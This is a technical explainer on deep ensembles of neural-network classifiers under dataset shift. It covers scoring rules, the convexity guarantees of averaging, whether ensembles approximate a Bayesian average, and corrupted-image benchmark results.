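# Deep ensembles under dataset shift: accuracy, calibration and uncertainty

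## What a deep ensemble is and how its predictions are scored under shift

A deep ensemble is a group of neural networks that are trained separately on the same task and whose predictions are averaged. The average tends to be right more often than a single network of the same kind, and its probabilities tend to be more trustworthy. Trustworthy probabilities matter when people act on them. For example, a hospital may want its software to send a scan to a radiologist whenever the top diagnosis has a probability below 90%.

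*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2017) gave the method its standard form. Engineers had long averaged networks to improve accuracy. The paper's new claim was that averaging also gives good uncertainty estimates, matching those of far more complicated methods. It is harder to determine whether those estimates stay good when new data no longer resemble the training data.

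### The recipe

The networks here are classifiers. For an input $x$, such as an image, a classifier with weights $\theta$ produces a probability $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ for each of $K$ classes. Its predicted class is the one with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence.

Training adjusts the weights to minimise a loss. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues require this loss to be a proper scoring rule, meaning a score whose expected value is best only when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. That sounds demanding, but cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, already qualifies. The rest is short. Draw $M$ sets of random starting weights. Train each network (each *member*) on the complete training set, with the examples in a fresh random order. Then average the members' probabilities:

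$$\bar p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_{\theta_m}(y \mid x).$$

The 2017 recipe also included adversarial training as an optional step, which adds training inputs that have been shifted slightly in the direction that raises the loss. This step helped on some datasets, though on one of them the improvement shrank as $M$ grew. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) left it out of *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, the best-known benchmark of uncertainty methods under shift.

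Older ensemble methods often gave each member a different sample of the data. Bagging, the classic version, draws $N$ examples with replacement from a training set of $N$. The chance that a given example is drawn at least once is $1-(1-1/N)^N$, which tends to $1-1/e \approx 0.632$ as $N$ grows, so each member learns from only about 63% of the distinct examples. Losing this data hurts neural networks, and bagging helps them little because different random starts already lead them to different solutions. In the 2017 experiments, bagging made results worse. An ensemble whose members differ only in starting weights and data order is a *seed ensemble*. If they also differ in architecture, training method or hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate), it is a *mixed ensemble*.

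Suppose two ensemble members classify a picture as either a cat or a dog. If one gives "cat" a probability of 0.95 and the other gives "dog" 0.95, their average is 0.5 for each class, so the ensemble is less confident than either member. If both give "cat" 0.95 and the picture shows a dog, the average for "cat" is still 0.95. Averaging can lower the confidence of a wrong answer only where members differ.

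An ensemble of $M$ networks needs $M$ training runs, which can go in parallel, $M$ sets of stored weights and $M$ passes through a network for every prediction. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommended $M=5$, and few people use many more because the gains shrink. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, their error rate was 22.2% with one network, 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten. Ovadia and colleagues used ten members. On a smaller image dataset, they found that growing the ensemble to 50 still helped, but five members gave most of the gain.

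### Shifted data and unknown classes

Dataset shift is a difference between the distribution of the training data and the distribution of the data a model receives in use. For example, a network might learn to detect pneumonia from one hospital's chest X-rays and then be used at a second hospital, where a different scanner produces images with different contrast. The disease is the same and every image still has a correct label, "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", but the pixels have changed. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Snoek and Nado, 2020), a blog post on the benchmark of the same name, describes pneumonia detectors whose accuracy varied greatly at hospitals outside their training data, partly because of subtle differences in how the images were taken and processed.

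Such X-rays are *shifted data*, meaning that the distribution has changed but the right answer is still among the known classes. A photograph of an airplane, given to a classifier trained only on cats and dogs, is *unknown-class data*. None of the classifier's possible answers is correct, so accuracy is meaningless, and the best it can do is spread its probabilities across the classes. On shifted data, accuracy will probably fall, and ideally confidence falls by the same amount, so that predictions made with 70% confidence are still right about 70% of the time.

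Many papers label both kinds "out-of-distribution", so it matters which kind the founding paper tested. Its abstract describes a test of "robustness to dataset shift", but its classification tests used inputs from classes absent from training. Networks trained on handwritten digits were tested on letters, those trained on photographed digits were tested on pictures of objects, and those trained on ImageNet's dogs were tested on its non-dog images. The ensemble's probabilities spread out on these inputs, and more so as $M$ grew. That is useful, but it is little evidence of how the ensemble handles shifted inputs from known classes, such as a smudged seven. Ovadia and colleagues ran what was, to their knowledge, the first large comparison under that kind of shift.

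Researchers usually sort the uncertainty itself into two kinds. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from noise in the data, such as an X-ray too blurred for anyone to read, and more training data would not remove it. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from limited knowledge, and more data could reduce it. An ensemble offers a way to tell them apart. Let $H[p]=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$ be the entropy of a set of probabilities, which is zero for a certain prediction and largest for an even spread. The usual measure of disagreement is then

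$$D(x) = H[\bar p] - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H[p_{\theta_m}].$$

The entropy of the average prediction counts as total uncertainty, the average of the members' entropies as aleatoric uncertainty, and the difference as epistemic uncertainty. In the cat-and-dog example, the average prediction has entropy 0.69 and each member's prediction has entropy 0.20, so the disagreement is 0.49. If both members had given 0.5 to each class, the total would also be 0.69 but the disagreement would be zero. In their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) stress that the split is a modelling convention, since the same variability can count as either kind depending on the chosen model and input features.

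### Four scores

Suppose there are $n$ labelled test examples. Let $\hat y_i$ be the predicted class for example $i$, $\hat p_i$ its confidence and $y_i$ the true class. Accuracy is the share of correct predictions,

$$\text{Acc}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf 1(\hat y_i=y_i),$$

and it ignores the probabilities altogether. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) looks only at the probability given to the true class:

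$$\text{NLL}=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log p(y_i\mid x_i).$$

It punishes confident mistakes without limit. Giving the true class 0.01 costs 4.6, and giving it 0.0001 costs 9.2, so a handful of terrible predictions can dominate the average. The Brier score is gentler. It is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the true label:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_{k=1}^K\big(p(k\mid x_i)-\mathbf 1(y_i=k)\big)^2.$$

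Lower is better for both. Brier scores are not always comparable across papers, because some authors also divide by $K$. The 2017 ImageNet scores, around 0.0003, are divided this way. Ovadia and colleagues also print the divided formula, but the scores in their tables cannot have been calculated with it, because they report 0.425 for a typical single network on corrupted ten-class images, and the divided score cannot exceed 0.2 with ten classes.

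The last score measures calibration alone. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain the idea with 100 predictions, each made with confidence 0.8: a calibrated network gets 80 of them right. Formally, $P(\hat Y=Y\mid\hat P=p)=p$ for every $p$. Nobody can check this at every value of $p$ with finite data, so expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the predictions into bins $B_1,\dots,B_J$ by confidence and averages the gaps:

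$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{j=1}^{J}\frac{|B_j|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_j)-\text{conf}(B_j)\big|,$$

where $\text{acc}(B_j)$ and $\text{conf}(B_j)$ are the accuracy and the mean confidence within a bin.

ECE is intuitive and nearly every paper reports it, but it is not a proper scoring rule, so a useless classifier can get a perfect score. For example, suppose a disease affects 10% of patients and a classifier labels every scan healthy with confidence 0.9. It is right 90% of the time, so its ECE is zero, yet it never finds a sick patient. A second classifier that is always right but always reports confidence 0.8 has an ECE of 0.2. The Brier score, where lower is better, correctly favors the second classifier, with 0.08 against 0.18. The first classifier also becomes miscalibrated under shift. At a clinic where 30% of patients are sick, its accuracy drops to 70% while its confidence stays at 90%, so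 its ECE rises to 0.2.

Binning also introduces errors into the ECE. Suppose that in a bin from 0.8 to 0.9, half the predictions have confidence 0.82 and are right 88% of the time, while the other half have confidence 0.88 and are right 82% of the time. Both halves are miscalibrated, but the bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so it contributes nothing to the ECE. Few, wide bins therefore tend to hide miscalibration. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) describes this cancellation, as well as sampling error in each bin's averages. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) reports underestimates for some networks and datasets even with the customary 15 equal bins. According to *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021), equal-width bins typically give lower values than bins that adapt to the data. ECE figures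 computed with different bins are not strictly comparable, and a gap of 0.01 between methods deserves little weight unless the NLL or Brier score shows a difference in the same direction.

### The rivals and what they cost

The cheapest rival is temperature scaling. A classifier's last layer produces a raw score $z_k$ for each class, and temperature scaling divides all of these scores by one constant $T$ before they become probabilities:

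$$p_T(k\mid x)=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A $T$ above 1 spreads the probabilities out, and a $T$ below 1 sharpens them. The engineer chooses the $T$ that minimises NLL on labelled data held out from training. Guo and colleagues popularised the method after finding that large networks at the time were much more confident than accurate. Dividing the scores by a positive number preserves their order, so the predicted class and accuracy don't change. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that no other linear rescaling of the scores has this property. The method is weak under shift because $T$ comes from in-distribution data and nothing updates it when the inputs change. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), temperature scaling changed one satellite-imagery network's ECE on images corrupted with cloud from 0.400 to 0.403.

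The other rivals start from Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian neural network has a whole probability distribution over its weights, given the training data $\mathcal D$, and its prediction averages over that distribution:

$$p(y\mid x,\mathcal D)=\int p(y\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid\mathcal D)\,dw.$$

This integral is intractable for networks of any useful size. Bayesian approximations replace $p(w\mid\mathcal D)$ with a simpler distribution, and most then average the predictions of $S$ networks with weights drawn at random from it.

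Monte Carlo dropout is the easiest to adopt because it does not change training. Dropout is a common training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step. Monte Carlo dropout also does this at prediction time, running the same input through the network $S$ times and averaging the results.

Variational inference gives every weight a mean and a spread, which doubles the number of parameters. Training tunes both so that the resulting distribution over the weights comes as close as possible to the true posterior. Ovadia and colleagues found the method promising on small image datasets but hard to get working on larger ones.

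Last-layer methods apply dropout or variational inference only to the final layer. They add little compute because the rest of the network runs once per input, but they don't account for uncertainty in the features that the earlier layers extract.

The Laplace approximation needs no new training. It fits a bell curve around a trained network's weights, wide in the directions where the loss is flat and narrow where it rises steeply. The method uses the loss's curvature matrix (the Hessian), which is enormous for a full network, so most users apply it to the last layer only.

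SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian) instead fits a Gaussian to the weights the optimiser passes through in the last phase of training, then draws $S$ networks from it.

The table lists computational requirements from Ovadia and colleagues and from Gillis and Trappenberg, with one pass through a single network counted as 1.

| Method | Work before use | Cost of one prediction |
|---|---|---|
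| Temperature scaling | Fit one constant on held-out data | 1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Ordinary training with dropout | $S$ |
| Variational inference | About twice the training cost | $S$ |
| Last-layer dropout or variational inference | Training with a random last layer | 1, plus $S-1$ passes through the last layer |
| Last-layer Laplace | Curvature computation after training | About 1 |
| SWAG | One training run with a modified schedule | $S$ |
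| Deep ensemble | $M$ training runs | $M$ |

Deep ensembles take a lot of computation to train and a lot of storage, but they can need less computation than dropout at prediction time. On their image datasets, Ovadia and colleagues used 128 draws for dropout and ten ensemble members, so dropout needed more computation to make predictions, though they also found that most of the benefit came with the first five draws. Gillis and Trappenberg suggest that the extra training may make an ensemble's members more varied. On their account, most of the approximations explore the neighbourhood of one solution, while members that start from different random weights end up at quite separate ones.

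### What the evidence has to settle

Ensembles do well on in-distribution data, but judging them under shift requires knowing whether they label shifted data more accurately than single networks do, and by how much. Calibration must be measured separately, because a method can lose accuracy and still give probabilities that match its lower accuracy. There are grounds for optimism on both counts. Averaging provably cannot give a worse Brier score than the members get on average, and ensembles came out ahead on artificially corrupted images both for Ovadia and colleagues and in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026). A separate question is whether members disagree more on shifted inputs, so that a user without labels could treat disagreement as a warning. Even if an ensemble is more accurate than its members, they could all fail together on the same images.

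All of these answers depend on what the ensemble is compared with. Most studies compare it with one of its own members, which was trained with a fraction of the compute. Gillis and Trappenberg recommend comparisons at matched compute, because much of the apparent advantage of ensembles comes with $M$ times the training compute. A larger single network with the same compute budget, or one with the same in-distribution accuracy, is a stronger baseline. Temperature scaling belongs in the comparison too. It takes little compute, and *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) points out that networks differ in their general level of confidence, which can mask other trends in calibration until each network has its own fitted temperature.

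## What averaging guarantees in theory

Averaging the members' probabilities never gives a worse NLL or Brier score than the members' average. This holds for every input and label, including shifted inputs and wrong labels. However, averaging can lower accuracy, though it usually improves it, and an ensemble of well-calibrated members can be miscalibrated.

### The guarantee for NLL and the Brier score

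The proof rests on convexity. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph, as with a bowl-shaped curve. Jensen's inequality states that a convex function $f$ has a value at the average that is at most the average of its values:

$$f\Big(\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M a_m\Big)\le\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M f(a_m).$$

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, apply this to both scores. Take one input with true class $y$. Let $p_m$ be member $m$'s list of $K$ probabilities, $\bar p$ the average of these lists, and $e_y$ the true label written as a list with a 1 for class $y$ and 0 elsewhere. The NLL is $-\log$ of the probability given to $y$ and the Brier score is a sum of squares. Both are convex, so

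$$-\log\bar p(y)\le\frac1M\sum_m-\log p_m(y),\qquad \|\bar p-e_y\|^2\le\frac1M\sum_m\|p_m-e_y\|^2.$$

Since both inequalities hold for each example, they also hold for the average over any dataset.

For example, two ensemble members classify a photograph of a cat as either "cat" or "dog". One gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.3, so the ensemble gives it 0.6. The members' NLLs are 0.11 and 1.20, which average 0.65, and the ensemble's is 0.51. Their Brier scores are 0.02 and 0.98, which average 0.50, and the ensemble's is 0.32.

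The guarantee is that the ensemble scores at least as well as its average member, not its best one. In this example the first member alone scores 0.02, far better than the ensemble. This hardly matters for a seed ensemble, because its members usually have similar scores over a whole dataset. But a mixed ensemble of one strong network and four weak ones may well do worse than the strong network alone. The guarantee also doesn't imply that an ensemble beats a larger single network trained with the same total compute.

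For the Brier score, the size of the gain has an exact formula. Write each member's error as its distance from the average plus the average's distance from the label:

$$\|p_m-e_y\|^2=\|p_m-\bar p\|^2+2(p_m-\bar p)\cdot(\bar p-e_y)+\|\bar p-e_y\|^2.$$

Now average over the members. The middle term vanishes because the differences $p_m-\bar p$ add up to zero, which leaves

$$\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m\|p_m-e_y\|^2}_{\text{members' mean Brier score}}-\underbrace{\|\bar p-e_y\|^2}_{\text{ensemble's Brier score}}=\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m\|p_m-\bar p\|^2}_{V(x)}.$$

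The right-hand side, $V(x)$, is the variance of the members' predictions, summed over the classes. In the cat example, each member is 0.3 away from the average on "cat" and 0.3 on "dog", so $V=0.09+0.09=0.18$, the difference between 0.50 and 0.32. Abe and colleagues print this identity with the sign reversed in their main text, which would make every ensemble worse than its members, but the derivation in their appendix ends with the right sign.

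A similar result dates from 1995, when Krogh and Vedelsby split an ensemble's error into the members' average error and a disagreement term. In *Popular Ensemble Methods*, Opitz and Maclin (1999) conclude from this that the ideal ensemble combines very accurate members that disagree as much as possible. These two aims conflict, because members that are nearly always right rarely disagree.

$V(x)$ does not depend on the true label, so one can calculate exactly how much averaging improves the Brier score on shifted data without labels. Calculating the ensemble's score itself does require labels, because it also depends on the members' mean score. For example, if both members give the cat a probability of 0.1, then $V=0$ and the ensemble has a poor score of 1.62, the same as each member.

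### Why accuracy can fall

Accuracy scores each prediction as right or wrong. This score is a step function of the predicted probabilities, which is not convex, so Jensen's inequality does not apply. If four of five members give "cat" a probability of 0.55 on a picture of a cat and the fifth gives it 0.05, four members are right, but the average is 0.45 and the ensemble predicts "dog". If every test image went this way, the members would have an average error of 20% and the ensemble would have an error of 100%. The ensemble's Brier score would still be better, at 0.605 against a mean of 0.685 for the members. The ensemble can also be right when most of its members are wrong. If four members give "cat" 0.45 and the fifth gives it 0.95, the average is 0.55.

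The classic argument for expecting an improvement is Condorcet's jury theorem from 1785. If each juror is right with the same probability, above one half, and jurors err independently, then a majority vote becomes more reliable as the jury grows. Hansen and Salamon proved a version for classifiers in 1990, in which the error falls to zero as the number of members goes to infinity. Opitz and Maclin warn that the assumptions rarely hold in practice. In the ImageNet results from 2017, a majority vote of the five networks would have been wrong on less than 8% of images if they had erred independently, but the actual ensemble was wrong on 19.1%. The members' errors are strongly correlated because they learn from the same data and some images are hard for all of them.

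Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *When are ensembles really effective?*, analyse majority votes, where each member casts one vote for its top class, without assuming independence. Without further conditions, the vote's error can be up to twice the members' average error, and they construct cases that reach this limit. In one, just under half of the members are perfect and the rest are all wrong on the same 10% of the data, so the average error is just over 5% but the vote is wrong on 10%. The factor-of-two limit does not hold for averaged probabilities, as in the example of the five members above.

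To rule out such cases, Theisen and colleagues introduce a condition they call competence. Let $W$ be the share of members that are wrong on a randomly chosen example. The ensemble is competent if, for every $t$ between 0 and $1/2$,

$$P\big(W\in[t,\tfrac12)\big)\ge P\big(W\in[\tfrac12,1-t]\big).$$

An ensemble is competent, roughly, if examples that a minority of its members get wrong are at least as common as examples that a majority of the mirror-image size get wrong (40% and 60%, for instance). A competent ensemble's vote is provably never less accurate than its average member. In the case above, $W$ is either zero or just over one half, so the condition fails.

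How much more accurate it is depends on the disagreement rate $R$, the chance that two randomly drawn members predict different classes. Let $\bar E$ be the members' average error and $E_{\text{vote}}$ the error of the vote. For a competent ensemble with $K$ classes,

$$\frac{R}{\bar E}\;\ge\;\frac{\bar E-E_{\text{vote}}}{\bar E}\;\ge\;\frac{2(K-1)}{K}\cdot\frac{R}{\bar E}-\frac{3K-4}{K}.$$

The middle term is the fraction of the average member's errors that voting removes. It cannot exceed the ratio of disagreement to error, because voting can correct a member's error only where members disagree. The lower bound guarantees an improvement only when this ratio is above 1 for two classes or above about 1.44 for ten.

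This ratio can fall under shift even when disagreement rises. Suppose that members are wrong on 10% of in-distribution images and disagree on 8%, and that after a shift they are wrong on 40% and disagree on 20%. Disagreement has more than doubled, but the ratio has fallen from 0.8 to 0.5, so voting can now remove at most 50% of the errors, down from 80%.

Theisen and colleagues checked whether competence holds for real ensembles. It held for networks of a common design on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. It also held on CIFAR-10.1, a second test set collected by the original procedure, and on the artificially corrupted test sets they tried. It failed slightly on two of seven language tasks, possibly because the test sets were small. Checking competence requires labels, so a user with only unlabelled shifted data must assume that it holds.

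The measured improvement followed the ratio closely, with a correlation of at least 0.96 in six of eight settings. Ensembles of modern networks had ratios below 1 only when every member fitted its training data perfectly, and in those cases voting helped little. Large language networks fine-tuned on small datasets also had ratios below 1 on all seven tasks. Random forests and samples from Bayesian neural networks gained much more from voting.

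### How averaging changes calibration

An ensemble's confidence on an input is never higher than the average of its members' confidences. If all the members prefer the same class, the two are equal. If they don't, each member's highest probability gets averaged with lower probabilities that other members give to that class. Abe and colleagues give an exact version of this for a quadratic measure of uncertainty,

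$$U(p)=1-\sum_k p(k)^2,$$

which is zero for a certain prediction and largest for an even spread. They show that $U(\bar p)$ equals the members' average $U$ plus $V(x)$, the same variance that measures the gain in Brier score.

$U(p)$ is also the expected Brier score that a prediction $p$ would have if its probabilities were correct. Averaging therefore lowers the actual Brier score by $V$ and raises this implied score by $V$. If the members are perfectly calibrated, their actual and implied scores match, so the ensemble's actual score is $2V$ lower than its implied score, and the ensemble is underconfident whenever its members disagree. If the members are overconfident, their actual score is higher than their implied score. Averaging shrinks this gap by $2V$, which makes the ensemble underconfident if $2V$ is larger than the gap.

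A toy example shows both effects. Two classifiers choose between two classes, always with 80% confidence, and they err independently. The ensemble averages their probabilities and picks at random when they tie. On in-distribution data, each classifier is right 80% of the time and therefore perfectly calibrated. Both are right on 64% of inputs and both are wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. When they agree, the ensemble's confidence is 80% but its accuracy is $0.64/0.68\approx94\%$. On the other 32% they disagree, and the ensemble has 50% confidence and 50% accuracy. Its ECE is $0.68\times0.14\approx0.10$, all from underconfidence.

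Now a shift reduces each classifier's accuracy to 60% while its confidence stays at 80%, so each has an ECE of 0.20. Both are right on 36% of inputs and both are wrong on 16%, so they agree on 52%. When they agree, their accuracy is $0.36/0.52\approx69\%$, much closer to their 80% confidence. The ensemble's ECE is about 0.06.

| Accuracy of each classifier | ECE, single | ECE, pair | Brier score, single | Brier score, pair |
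|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (in-distribution) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| 60% (shifted) | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.47 |

The Brier score improves in both rows, as it must, although the ECE gets worse in the first. The pair is only as accurate as a single classifier in both rows, because breaking ties at random doesn't improve accuracy. But the pair makes it possible to distinguish reliable predictions from coin flips. In this example, the pair is better calibrated than a single classifier whenever accuracy is below about 74%.

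The example overstates the benefit of ensembling under shift because it assumes independent errors. Let $a$ be the accuracy and $s$ the share of inputs on which the two classifiers disagree. Each disagreement lowers the confidence from 0.8 to 0.5, so the pair's ECE is $|0.8-0.3s-a|$. If correlated errors halve the disagreement, the ECE is 0.05 in-distribution and 0.13 under shift. If the classifiers always agree, the ensemble is as overconfident as either one alone. Averaging improves calibration under shift only to the extent that members disagree and are overconfident. Because disagreement lowers confidence, averaging individually calibrated members can produce an underconfident ensemble, so the order of averaging and temperature scaling matters.

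### Are ensembles approximately Bayesian?

The results so far hold however the ensemble members were produced. Many researchers have looked to Bayesian statistics for a further reason to trust ensembles. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented ensembles as an alternative to Bayesian methods, but Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, argue that an ensemble is a good approximation to the Bayesian average.

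Wilson and Izmailov argue that the goal is to get the average prediction right, which doesn't require a faithful picture of the whole posterior (the distribution over weights given the training data). Two sets of weights that produce nearly the same function are redundant, however probable both are. Many samples from around one solution may therefore add little, while ensemble members at separate solutions each add something new. For this reason, they consider ensembles a better approximation to the average than the methods usually called Bayesian.

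One objection is that Bayesian averaging differs from model combination. Bayesian averaging assumes that one setting of the weights is correct and that the data are too few to identify it, so with more data it converges on a single hypothesis. Some ensemble methods instead combine several hypotheses into a richer model and never converge on one. Wilson and Izmailov reply that a deep ensemble retrains one architecture on the same data, so it should converge as the posterior does.

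They support the argument with a small regression problem, for which they have a near-exact reference from 200 chains of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate way of drawing weights from the posterior. The predictions of 50 independently trained networks resembled the reference, with wide uncertainty in the gaps between clusters of data. Variational inference was extremely overconfident in those gaps. The ensemble quickly got closer to the reference as members were added, but drawing more samples barely helped variational inference. This is good evidence for one small problem but much weaker evidence about image classifiers.

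He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, reach a less friendly conclusion by studying networks of unlimited width. In that limit, with squared error as the loss, the function a member ends up with has a closed form:

$$f_\infty(x)=f_0(x)-\Theta(x,\mathcal X)\,\Theta(\mathcal X,\mathcal X)^{-1}\big(f_0(\mathcal X)-\mathcal Y\big).$$

Here $f_0$ is the random function that the network computes before training, and $\mathcal X$ and $\mathcal Y$ are the training inputs and targets. The kernel $\Theta$ measures how strongly a training step on one input changes the output at another. Training subtracts a correction from $f_0$ so that the result fits the data.

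All variation between members comes from $f_0$, which has its own covariance kernel $\mathcal K$. For the ensemble to sample from a Bayesian posterior, $\mathcal K$ would have to match $\Theta$, the kernel that governs the correction. In a standard network, however, $\mathcal K$ equals only the last layer's contribution to $\Theta$, so the starting functions lack the variance from the earlier layers. A standard ensemble in this limit is therefore not a sample from the Bayesian posterior. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (2026) repeats this conclusion.

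He and colleagues supply the missing variance by adding to each member a random function that training leaves unchanged. In the infinite-width limit, the ensemble then samples from an exact posterior, with almost no extra computation. He and colleagues prove that the modified ensemble's predictions are more conservative than a standard ensemble's. In experiments with ordinary networks, the modified ensemble sometimes did better than standard ensembles on data from outside the training distribution.

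The two positions are compatible. Wilson and Izmailov claim that ensembles come close to the Bayesian average, and He and colleagues show that they miss it in one idealised case, which does not include finite classifiers trained with cross-entropy. Abe and colleagues tested real classifiers. An exact Bayesian model should show more variance on unfamiliar inputs, even among inputs that its individual predictions treat as equally noisy. Abe and colleagues found this difference in a small Gaussian process example (a Bayesian model with an exact solution), but in thirteen deep ensembles it was a few percentage points at most or not statistically significant. They take no side on whether ensembles approximate Bayesian averaging, but they advise against treating members as true posterior samples. Gillis and Trappenberg list ensembles as a separate family from Bayesian networks.

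### Why a more exact Bayesian average can do worse under shift

The dispute matters less on shifted data than it may seem, because being closer to the Bayesian answer can reduce accuracy. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to compute near-exact Bayesian predictions. Covariate shift means that the inputs change while the relation between input and label stays the same. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the Bayesian average beat a single conventionally trained network by more than five percentage points. On the most heavily pixelated images, the Bayesian average was right 44% of the time and the single network 69%.

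Their explanation starts with MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits in which the pixels near the border are black, with value zero, in every training image. A first-layer unit computes a weighted sum of the pixels, so the weight on a black pixel is always multiplied by zero and doesn't affect how well the network fits the data. The posterior is proportional to the prior (the distribution assumed before training) times the fit to the data. Since this weight doesn't change the fit, its posterior is the same as its prior, and every sample from the posterior gives it a random value.

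The random weights on border pixels are harmless until a corrupted image gives those pixels nonzero values. Each border pixel then feeds a random amount into the network. Averaging many samples does not cancel this randomness, because the units pass on positive sums but replace negative ones with zero. If the rest of a unit's input adds up to zero, the border pixel has value $c$, and its weight is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation $\alpha$, then the unit's average output is about $0.4\,\alpha|c|$ instead of zero.

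Conventional training instead looks for the single most probable setting of the weights, and the usual prior amounts to weight decay, a penalty on large weights. This penalty shrinks a weight to zero if it doesn't affect the fit, so the network ignores the pixel even when it lights up.

Border pixels are the simplest case of a result that Izmailov and colleagues prove for any linear relation that holds throughout the training inputs. If two neighbouring pixels always have the same value, the data constrain the sum of their weights but not the difference, and that difference affects the output when a corruption makes the pixels differ. For convolutional networks, which apply the same weights to every small patch of an image, the relation has to hold within all patches.

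The theory predicts that random noise should hurt Bayesian networks more than rotating or shifting an image, because noise breaks such relations while geometric changes mostly preserve them. The Bayesian networks did perform worst on noise and best on geometric changes. In a more direct test on MNIST, the researchers added noise only along the 50 directions in which the training images vary least. The Bayesian average performed much worse, while the conventional network was barely affected. When the noise was along the 50 directions of greatest variation, the two were about equally robust.

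Ensembles of ten conventionally trained networks mostly avoided the problem. With a convolutional network on foggy or brightened digits, one version of the Bayesian average did no better than guessing, while the ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy. On photographs of house numbers, the Bayesian average was nearly 20 points behind both the ensemble and a single network. These experiments used small networks because sampling took hours on eight processors even at that size. The 44% result was an exception and came from a larger network.

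This is consistent with Jensen's inequality. The Bayesian average still has a better NLL than its own samples have on average, but those samples have random weights in untrained directions, and the conventional network is not one of them. The failure does weaken the Bayesian explanation of why ensembles are robust. Wilson and Izmailov, who also co-wrote the 2021 paper, had argued that ensembles work well because they approximate the Bayesian average, but in these directions ensembles do better because they depart from it.

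Izmailov and colleagues also tried to repair the Bayesian method by giving the first-layer weights a prior with very little variance in the directions where the training data do not vary. This made the Bayesian average competitive with ensembles on several shifts, though it was still worse than a single network on images with altered contrast. In their analysis, an ensemble's protection comes mainly from weight decay. Without it, a weight on an always-black pixel keeps its random starting value, so the ensemble members apply arbitrary weights to the shifted data, much as the Bayesian samples do.

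## Benchmarks with artificially corrupted data

How much averaging helps calibration under shift depends on how overconfident the members are and how much they disagree, which researchers have to measure. They most often do this by corrupting a test set. They take labelled images that the networks have not seen, blur them slightly, score every method, and repeat with more blur to plot performance against the amount of blur. Because the objects and labels stay the same, any change in the scores must come from the blur.

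Artificial corruption leaves out much of what changes in real use. A second hospital may have older patients and more pneumonia as well as a different scanner, but a blurred test set contains the same objects in the same proportions as the original. Benchmark designers also choose the types and strengths of corruption, and an average over their choices may not suit a deployed system that receives foggy images every day but never pixelated ones. These tests can show which method holds up best as a known kind of damage gets worse, but they cannot be used to predict how much accuracy or calibration a network will lose at a new hospital.

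### The 2019 benchmark

Gillis and Trappenberg call the benchmark by Ovadia and colleagues the "canonical demonstration" that ensembles degrade most gracefully. It compares seven methods: a single network, the same network with temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, variational inference, last-layer versions of dropout and variational inference, and an ensemble of ten networks trained from different random seeds. Except on ImageNet, an automated search chose each method's hyperparameters by their likelihood on uncorrupted held-out data.

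For the image tests, Ovadia and colleagues trained 20-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and 50-layer networks on ImageNet. They then distorted both test sets in 16 ways that Hendrycks and Dietterich had designed, such as noise, blur and simulated weather. Each distortion came in five strengths, which makes 80 corrupted copies of each test set. The table gives each method's median score and 75th-percentile ECE over these copies. Lower scores are better.

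| Method | CIFAR-10 ECE, median | CIFAR-10 ECE, 75th percentile | CIFAR-10 Brier, median | ImageNet ECE, median | ImageNet ECE, 75th percentile | ImageNet Brier, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.425 | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.733 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.392 | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.726 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.349 | 0.043 | 0.109 | 0.754 |
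| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.299 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.667 |

On ImageNet, the ensemble had the best score in every column. On a typical corrupted copy, the single network's confidence differed from its accuracy by about 10 percentage points, and the ensemble's by about 3. The ensemble was also the most accurate method on the corrupted images.

The methods are closer on CIFAR-10. Dropout matches the ensemble's median ECE, and at the 25th percentile both dropout (0.021) and temperature scaling (0.022) are slightly better calibrated than the ensemble (0.031), as one would expect if averaging makes an ensemble a little underconfident on nearly clean images. The ensemble's advantage comes from the badly corrupted copies. Even there it is far from calibrated, with an ECE above 0.110 on a quarter of the copies.

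Dropout's results on ImageNet show that ECE alone can be misleading. Its median ECE was less than half the single network's, but its Brier score was worse. The Brier score also depends on how well predictions separate the classes, so dropout probably made the probabilities better calibrated but less informative.

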